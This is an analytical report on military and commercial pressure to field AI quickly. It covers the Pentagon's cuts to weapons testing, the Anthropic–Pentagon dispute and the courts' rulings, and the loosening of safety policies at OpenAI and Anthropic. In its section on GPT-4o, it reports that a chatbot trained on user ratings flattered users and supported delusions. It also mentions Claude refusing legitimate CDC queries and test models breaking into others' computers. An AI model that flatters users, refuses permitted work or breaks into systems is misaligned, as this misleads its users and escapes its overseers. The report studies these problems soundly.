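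Governments have made a few broad promises. The United States started a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but neither China nor Russia had signed it by November 2023 (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this does not clarify what a drone can do.

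Talks between American and Chinese experts have gone into more detail, covering loss of control, shared terminology and confidence-building measures, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Probasco and colleagues think that binding commitments are unlikely but that more discussion could produce minimum technical standards for AI decision aids. Neither government appears to have started sharing its test practices with the other.

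## Has rivalry with China loosened American testing of autonomous weapons?

Since May 2025 the United States has reduced independent oversight of its weapons tests and given officials new power to waive testing rules. Rivalry with China is one reason, along with cost savings and ideology. There is no public proof that an unreliable autonomous weapon has reached American troops as a result.

### "Speed wins"

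On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. He wrote that "speed wins" and told the military to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it, but he may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes a January speech in which he used nearly the same words and also complained about "committee cycles measured in months and years". Either way, he wanted officials to stop waiting for something they would normally settle first.

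He listed test and evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with data sharing, contracting and hiring, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also had the Pentagon's research chief set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that is not in law. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not law, so in principle the board could waive the tests and senior review that the directive requires. The directive lets the deputy secretary waive that review, but only for urgent military need. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a list of the board's waivers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board has waived requirements for a weapon.

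The strategy also changes what managers have to show their superiors. Seven leading projects, including one on new ways to fight with AI-enabled weapons, report monthly on how quickly they deploy their systems. The Pentagon's AI office ranks other projects "by speed and impact", and future funding is to depend mainly on how much the military uses a system and how much it helps the mission. None of these criteria measures how often a system picks the wrong target. A manager who spends two months testing whether a drone mistakes civilian vehicles for targets would rank lower on speed and probably gain nothing on the other criteria.

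Frequent software updates make the problem worse. Hegseth wants new commercial AI models in service within 30 days of their public release. That deadline applies to general-purpose models, not to drone recognition software, but he also wants AI updates in general to go out "faster than the enemy can adapt". If a target recogniser changed every 30 days, testers would need 3,000 error-free trials each month, or 100 a day, to support a claim that its error rate is below 0.1 percent. Good simulation could make that feasible, but a smaller test staff would find it hard.

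Hegseth did not mention China in the memo. He wrote about "adversaries" and an "AI arms race", but he also attributed the race to accelerating innovation in America's private sector. Some of the pressure therefore comes from American companies, whose latest models make the military's older ones look outdated regardless of what China does.

### The rewrite that hasn't appeared

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. CSIS notes that the Pentagon must then review the directive every year. The first two versions were ten years apart.

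NSPM-11 is meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen explains that, in practice, these terms mean a system must perform as required, hold up in conditions its designers did not expect, follow the commander's intent, and let people stop it when it goes wrong. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, expects agencies to test systems before deployment, monitor them in use and build a dedicated test range.

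In the same article, Michael Horowitz, who argues elsewhere that militaries want weapons that work, was more sceptical. He saw "more continuity than change" in the policy itself and thought it made sense to update the directive because the technology had advanced, but he questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI. By contrast, the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare.

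Nobody outside the government can yet say which prediction was better. The president's deadline for the update was 3 September 2026. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and the Pentagon did not appear to have published one by early December. The 2023 rules on testing, limits on time and area, and senior review therefore seem to remain in force. The Pentagon would probably have met the deadline if it had been desperate to drop those rules, but the delay could also be ordinary slowness. In the meantime, the Barrier Removal Board gives officials a way around the rules.

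The Pentagon's existing directive permits autonomous weapons, provided that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a human operator in the loop, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS in June, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

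### Objections in Congress

Within a week, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the 90-day deadline. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident, because an angry host government could then close its bases or airspace to American forces.

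If China could drive American forces out of a country by tricking their drones into attacking a bus, rivalry would be a reason to test the drones more thoroughly against deception, contrary to the usual argument that competition weakens testing. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this danger, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to Replicator, had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

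In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association. The Barrier Removal Board could then no longer waive the review. The bill would also set testing criteria and require that operators be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon. It would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help detect errors too rare for any one unit to notice.

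The committee's Republican majority accepted this text, most of which came from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Part of it came from Senator Mark Kelly, whose provision on human authority over lethal force is the subject of O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. But the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, so the committee was not trying to slow the military down. The draft also assigns a test office to check that these systems work against an adaptive enemy, though the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

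Members of Congress often justify speed by pointing to rivals. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy had to account for the new capabilities adversaries would bring into battle. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among four threatening countries. The committee complained that the military bought innovative technology too slowly and recommended nearly $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request for drones, munitions, shipbuilding and other priorities.

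### Half the testers, and a new route around them

The Senate draft relies on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office that independently judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. An outside check matters because the Army, Navy and Air Force, which run their own tests, also want their programmes to succeed.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that would leave DOT&E with about half its staff. The office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). His plan would leave 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a larger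 cut, from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, but many of the 126 were empty. It also reports that the order ended the office's contractor support within seven days.

Defense News, drawing on a June 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, describes a partial recovery to 45 positions by September 2025. (That is also the sum of the 30 civilians and 15 military staff in the plan, so it may not have been a recovery at all.)

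The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 a year later. It had ranged from 237 to 266 in previous years. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. But the staff shrank faster, from 94 people to 45, so the number of programmes per person rose from under three to almost four. The office had also lost its contractors. Staff told GAO that they now had to cover weapons outside their fields.

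Two of the losses matter particularly for autonomous weapons. Staff reported gaps in their expertise on electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that makes armies want autonomy. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies. The office did protect some capacity and created new units for cyber and space.

DOT&E had never overseen many of the Pentagon's fastest programmes. The military can develop a weapon through the "middle tier of acquisition", a route that skips some of the usual steps and is meant to take no more than five years. By February 2026 only 15 of about 110 such programmes were on DOT&E's oversight list, partly because the law doesn't explicitly require the office to oversee them. DOT&E staff warned GAO that the armed services could use such fast routes to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires.

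Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO concluded weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". These shortfalls matter most when they lead to attacks on the wrong target, which troops are unlikely to notice for themselves.

DOT&E may also have lost influence. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes GAO's finding that senior civilians had put DOT&E "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes. Hegseth eliminated nearly all those senior posts. Generals will find it easier to ignore a junior official's report that a weapon is not ready.

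### What ten AI projects told the auditors

A second GAO review, published on 14 October 2026, looked at AI projects directly. According to NPR, GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different weapon or tool. The projects used AI to identify targets, process surveillance or help commanders make decisions, so not all of them were weapons.

GAO asked about six "responsible AI" tenets that the Pentagon set out in 2021, which call for oversight, verification and monitoring in real time. Ten projects is a tiny sample of the more than 300 under way. The last column below gives the range that would be statistically plausible for all of them if GAO had chosen the ten at random:

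| Official's answer | Projects | Plausible share of all projects |
|---|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 of 10 | 12–74% |
| Did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

Any AI tool for choosing targets carries some risk in battle, so a team that has found none may not have looked very hard. The six projects with identified risks are therefore not necessarily the ones to worry about. The answers about monitoring are more troubling, because a developer who does not monitor a system after fielding it cannot learn from its mistakes. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, and most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which are non-binding guidelines.

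The group that teaches the rest of the Pentagon about the tenets is also very small. In 2023 it was allowed to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts. GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to address this but had not acted on it by 22 October.

GAO's survey has no earlier figures for comparison, so it cannot show that standards fell. Answers to the same survey in 2023 might have been just as poor.

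### The case for moving faster

Hegseth summed up his reasoning in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers who wait years for a perfect weapon have to fight with an old one in the meantime, and some may die because of it. In its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), GAO found that the Pentagon's major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver anything usable. A drone that took that long would probably face jammers its designers did not know about.

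But testing does not seem to be the main cause of the delays. The average covers the most expensive programmes, such as submarines and bombers, and GAO blames unrealistic schedules and immature technology. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the fast route with immature technology, and some finished it with nothing that troops could use. Steckler's August 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment lists eight bottlenecks, which also suggests that the delays have many causes. Rushing immature technology may therefore produce late weapons more often than dangerous ones. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that programmes on the fast route should start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately.

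Officials also argue that troops find faults faster than testers do. Hegseth's January strategy calls for "continuous field experimentation", in which operators try a system and developers respond within days. Their argument has considerable merit, because test ranges are artificial and a soldier who uses a drone every day will find problems that no test plan included.

In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers from the start, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon fully accepted only seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. Hegseth also asked for more feedback from users, but he cut the number of independent testers, whereas GAO wanted users and testers to work together.

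Feedback from the field also gives developers a distorted picture of a weapon's errors. In a hypothetical example, troops use a drone with target recognition 1,000 times. It misses the target 300 times and attacks the wrong vehicle 10 times. Operators report 270 of the misses but only one of the wrong attacks, because the other nine happen out of sight. Developers would naturally respond by lowering the drone's threshold for attacking, which would produce fewer misses but more wrong attacks. In the next round of feedback, the drone would probably appear to have improved.

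The argument for speed is strongest for weapons that shoot down drones, since the alternative may be to let an attacking drone hit its target. In October 2026 Hegseth ordered faster purchases of these weapons (Vincent, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, 2026). A spokesperson said the task force in charge would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". A corrected version of the order followed in November (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026). Because these weapons attack equipment, they endanger bystanders less than a drone that hunts vehicles would, but friendly aircraft may still be at risk, as the Patriot accidents of 2003 showed.

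### A command built for speed

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. Oliverio (2026) writes in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the command is meant to make up for a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology. The Senate committee's June draft had already called for a command for robotics and autonomous systems.

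According to a 30 November memo described in Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October. A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress, but the two officials in charge wrote that the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass legislation. They describe the mission as rapidly building and sustaining large numbers of cheap unmanned systems.

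The plan could affect testing because the command may get its own power to buy weapons. An organisation that buys drones, trains people to use them and has to show quick results will have little reason to look for faults that only bystanders would notice. A strong outside test office could compensate, but DOT&E is much weaker than it was. The command does not exist yet, so for now the plan is evidence only of the Pentagon's priorities.

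### Was China the reason?

A weapon is fielded prematurely only if it falls short of a known standard or alternative. Nobody has publicly identified an American autonomous weapon that fell short in this way and entered service after these changes. GAO found a higher risk that faulty weapons would reach troops, but no case in which one had. American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the 2026 war with Iran, but NOTUS attributes the mistake to reportedly outdated data that labelled the school a military facility. Better tests of autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike.

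The absence of a known case is less reassuring than it would have been in 2024, because fewer people are now looking for one. Congress told DOT&E to report on how the reorganisation had affected its testing, but as of May 2026 the office had missed the deadline. Officials also still say little about which weapons go through the directive's senior review, as DefenseScoop notes in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

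Hegseth clearly knew that he was accepting more risk, since he said so. Whether he did it because of China is less clear, as the reasons that officials gave for each decision suggest:

| Decision | Main reasons given | Rival mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the test office, May 2025 | Redundant work, faster fielding, saving $300 million a year | None in press accounts of the order |
| AI strategy, January 2026 | A race in military AI, slow bureaucracy, "social ideology" in AI models | Unnamed "adversaries" |
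| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Faster adoption of AI, fewer restrictions from the Biden years | China, in the wider AI agenda |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, September 2026 | Slow purchasing, the need for cheap drones in large numbers | None in its stated mission |

The cut to the test office (DOT&E) seems to have been meant mostly to save money. Hegseth told the office to drop work that was redundant or not required by law, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), and he promised savings. The administration was cutting civilian staff across the government at the time, including in departments with no military rival, so DOT&E would probably have lost people even if China had been no threat.

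Ideology had more influence on the January strategy. Hegseth redefined responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The passage is about diversity policies and the limits that AI companies place on the use of their models, and doesn't mention testing. The redefinition may still have weakened the 2021 tenets indirectly, because Hegseth also ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy.

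Rivalry with China did not force the United States to weaken its test office. The previous administration also feared China's military growth and launched Replicator in response, yet in fiscal year 2024 DOT&E received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of programmes on the fast route. The two administrations faced the same rival but made different choices about testing, as the Army and Air Force did with their missiles in the 1950s.

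Fear of rivals probably did more to shape the January strategy. Without a rival, it would be hard to justify an order to weigh risks as if the country were at war, or a board with the power to waive test requirements. The best evidence that rivalry had led to premature fielding would be a waiver that excused a weapon from its tests and cited a Chinese programme as the reason. No such waiver is publicly known.

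## Does customers' demand for reliability slow frontier AI developers?

Customers push frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, to fix faults that show up in everyday use. They put much less pressure on developers to prevent rare disasters or harm to other people. When the developer Anthropic refused in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, partly because it thought the models were too unreliable, the Pentagon blacklisted it.

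### Why competition might make AI safer

Horowitz argues that militaries want weapons that work. The commercial version of his argument is that customers want AI models that work, so a careless developer will lose them to a careful one. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield examined this idea in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three were at OpenAI. They started from the economics of product safety, in which customers who know how safe each product is will avoid the dangerous ones or pay less for them. Selling a dangerous product also damages a company's reputation and invites lawsuits and regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers for years therefore has a selfish reason to be careful.

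Askell and colleagues thought these incentives were real but probably weaker for AI than for other industries, and that a race could weaken them further. If coming first is worth much more than coming second, a company will stop spending on safety once an extra dollar brings a bigger return from speed. Drug companies also gain from being first, but they do not generally race to sell untested medicines. According to the paper, this is most plausibly because regulators, courts and customers together penalize them for their failures. Pressure from customers alone might not be enough to prevent such a race.

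The paper also concedes that being first may not be worth much in AI, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and from how the market responds. In that case, developers would have less reason to cut corners.

### What customers cannot see or price

A customer can easily compare how often two models make ordinary mistakes, but hardly ever sees the rare failures that matter most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company asks an AI model 120,000 questions a year and has to choose between two models:

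| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 1 in 50 answers | 1 in 100 answers |
| Dangerous failures | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Ordinary errors the company gets in a year | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous failure in a year | 1% | 11% |
| Dangerous failures a year among 100,000 such companies | 1,200 | 12,000 |

Most companies would choose model B because it makes half as many ordinary errors, and about nine in ten of its customers would go a year without a dangerous failure. Its developer would then win more business, even though its model was ten times as dangerous.

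Customers could learn about these failures from each other only if they could trace the harm to the model. Askell and colleagues point out that customers cannot evaluate the safety of complex AI models themselves, just as they cannot evaluate the software in an aircraft. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to blame on any one company. Developers may not know how dangerous their models are either, because neural networks are hard to interpret.

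Even a well-informed customer has little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. The paper's example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. The drone that mistakes a bus for a tank likewise endangers people other than its buyer.

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that each year on removing the risk.

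Customers have the least influence over what happens before a model goes on sale. If a model under test broke into another company's computers or was stolen, the harm would come before anyone had bought it. A customer who later found the finished model excellent might never hear about the incident.

### The chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model (Georgetown Law, *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*). Users soon reported that it had become absurdly flattering and would even support delusions and destructive ideas (VentureBeat, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, 2025). On 29 April OpenAI announced that it had restored an earlier version.

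This is good evidence that a developer will act quickly on a fault that its users can see. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and many of them could spot the flattery in an ordinary conversation. But the fault was also easy to act on, because OpenAI had a working earlier version to return to and withdrawing the update didn't mean giving up a major new product. OpenAI didn't mention losing customers, so the case shows that it responded to complaints, which is weaker than showing that buyers had left.

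Customers had also helped to cause the problem. OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had given too much weight to such short-term feedback, which pushed the model towards supportive but insincere answers. People apparently liked being flattered in a single answer but disliked a chatbot that flattered everyone about everything. A developer that trains its model to win customers' approval for each answer can therefore make its product less reliable, as a drone maker can by relying on operators' reports.

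OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let more users test models before release. Public criticism may also have improved its explanation. The programmer Simon Willison called the first one "relatively thin" but welcomed a fuller account, published a few days later, of how OpenAI creates and tests its updates (Willison 2025). Such accounts provide some of the information that Askell and colleagues thought customers lacked.

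### What a large buyer can demand

Governments and big companies can test a model before they rely on it. Before the Pentagon used any new version of Claude, Anthropic's model, the department and outside cloud providers ran their own security tests and evaluations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with people's. Such tests would reveal common errors but probably not very rare ones, which would take an impractical number of trials to find.

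Customers' demand for reliability can also lead developers to loosen restrictions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its prompts. For the CDC, a model that refused legitimate questions was unreliable. Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model usable, with fewer restrictions. That was probably sensible for an agency that studies diseases, but a developer under pressure from many such customers might loosen its safeguards for people it knows much less about.

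These cases show what buyers can ask for, but not how often they choose or drop a model because of its errors. Anthropic told the court that its government customers had only praised Claude's performance, but this is weak evidence because it comes from the seller. Surveys of companies that had switched models, the prices insurers charge to cover AI errors, or the damages courts make developers pay would be much better evidence.

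### Why Anthropic refused the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon still gave the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy extended this demand to all the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

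Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for objecting to fully autonomous weapons and to mass surveillance. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that using them this way would put American soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted. He objected to mass surveillance mainly because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, so a more accurate model would not have removed his objection.

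In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, Amodei wrote that Anthropic based the proposed limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail. A developer may well know more about this than its customer. But Amodei's public statement included no error rate, so outsiders could not judge how far Claude fell short or how well it would have had to perform before Anthropic changed its mind.

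Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised those concerns. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

Anthropic refused, and on the day of the deadline President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Anthropic said the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

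### The government's reply

The government argued mainly about who should decide. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, wrote that military authority belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, objected to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

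This argument is serious because the Pentagon's own safety standard makes accepting a risk a military decision. A supplier that prohibited the use, rather than just warning the Pentagon about Claude's errors, was making that decision itself. Voters have no say over Amodei, but they can remove a president who accepts too much risk.

The Pentagon had also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, Anthropic's restrictions would have had little practical effect on the Pentagon. That also makes it harder to argue that the Pentagon was about to field an unreliable weapon.

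In a memo of 2 March, Michael made a separate argument about reliability, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Amodei had already assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

Michael and Amodei therefore worried about different kinds of failure. Michael feared that Claude would stop working when the military needed it, which would reduce mission reliability. Amodei feared that mistakes would kill the wrong people, which for a weapon would mean unintended engagements.

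The California court found no support for Michael's fear. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and could not see the department's prompts. Its ban on autonomous warfare was therefore a much weaker safeguard than a lock in a fuze. The ban was a contract term that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce, and the company might not have known if the Pentagon had broken it.

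### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged two designations under different laws, and the courts reached opposite results:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under a 2018 procurement law |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Set aside the other designation, under an older and narrower law |
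| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law, by two votes to one |

The California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The court also noted that the government kept discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, which was hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage.

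The appeals court applied a law with a broader definition of risk. The majority, whose opinion is quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that its motives did not matter. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

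The judges in the majority had also been concerned that AI models are unpredictable. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Amodei gave a similar reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. But if unpredictability justified excluding Claude, it would presumably also count against the models that replaced Claude.

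On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

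### Reliability or control?

The dispute is poor evidence that the Pentagon wants unreliable weapons. If Anthropic had agreed to "all lawful uses", that would not have put Claude into a weapon, and Directive 3000.09 would still have required tests before the military fielded one. The Pentagon could have demanded the right to decide whether to use Claude in weapons and then chosen not to.

A dispute only about reliability might also have been easier to settle, because the two sides could have agreed on tests that Claude had to pass before Anthropic lifted its ban on autonomous weapons. Michael recalled a different proposal from a meeting in December 2025, under which the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic in real time to ask for an exception. A military would have an obvious reason to reject that, however reliable the model was.

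The dispute is better evidence against the idea that competition between sellers makes AI safer. Hegseth did not complain that Claude performed badly, and he could do without it because other companies were willing to sell without the same limits. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reports that 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September. Competition let the Pentagon replace a seller that had raised a safety objection, whether or not the new models were more reliable.

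Askell and colleagues had predicted that companies would be more willing to act responsibly if they had little to lose when their rivals did not follow. Anthropic, however, told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Consumers may have made up for some of this, since TechCentral.ie reported that Claude had surged in popularity with them. The surge is weak evidence that the public rewards caution about weapons, because consumers could have been attracted by Anthropic's stand on surveillance or by a better chatbot.

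Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. A supplier could still warn the Pentagon that its model was unreliable without prohibiting any use, and the majority's reasoning does not seem to penalise a warning by itself. But Michael had held it against Anthropic that an executive had asked about one operation, so other suppliers may hesitate to ask such questions.

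## Do frontier AI developers relax safety rules when rivals move ahead?

Anthropic gave up a promise to stop training dangerous models partly because of competition, and OpenAI's rules allow it to weaken its safeguards if a rival acts recklessly. But in the second half of 2026, both companies halted some training while rivals were close behind, usually after a model being tested had broken into somebody else's computers.

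### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company must do about models that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified them.

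The April 2025 version included an exception. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote when it announced the update. In the framework itself, the exception also covers a rival that has only developed such a system. OpenAI first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened. It can then relax its safeguards only if:

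- this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's exception drew criticism, but the exception has some logic. If a rival's model will already help anyone make a biological weapon, OpenAI's safeguards achieve little, because a terrorist can use the rival's model instead.

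The logic is weaker if the rival has some safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year want help with a biological weapon and the rival's model helps 80 of them. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of the other 20, about 80 people get help in total. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 30 percent, its model helps 14 more people, and the total rises to 94. OpenAI would still be more protective than its rival, which stops only 20 percent. Preventing such an increase therefore depends on the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

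The argument for relaxing safety rules in response to a rival fails almost completely for models that cause harm without a malicious user, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's accidents any less harmful. If the rival's model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster in a year and OpenAI's has a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one disaster is about 6 percent. If OpenAI let its own risk rise to 4 percent, the combined chance would be about 9 percent.

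OpenAI does not seem to have announced using the exception. There is other evidence of haste, since The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI said it relied more on automated tests because it now released models more often. The more frequent releases could be a response to rivals, but also to better methods for improving models.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

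The clearest evidence for a race to the bottom comes from Anthropic. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that promise with what Semafor described as more flexible responses.

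Anthropic said it made the change partly because of what its rivals were doing. It argued in the new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

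This is the same fear of being the only one to wait that drives the security dilemma between armies. Anthropic's decision also comes close to meeting the test for premature fielding, because the company had set its own standard, knew that it was lowering it, and named competition as a reason. But the case lacks a dangerous model that Anthropic trained or released after February and that the old promise would have stopped, so the evidence shows that competition weakened a rule, but not that it changed what the company built.

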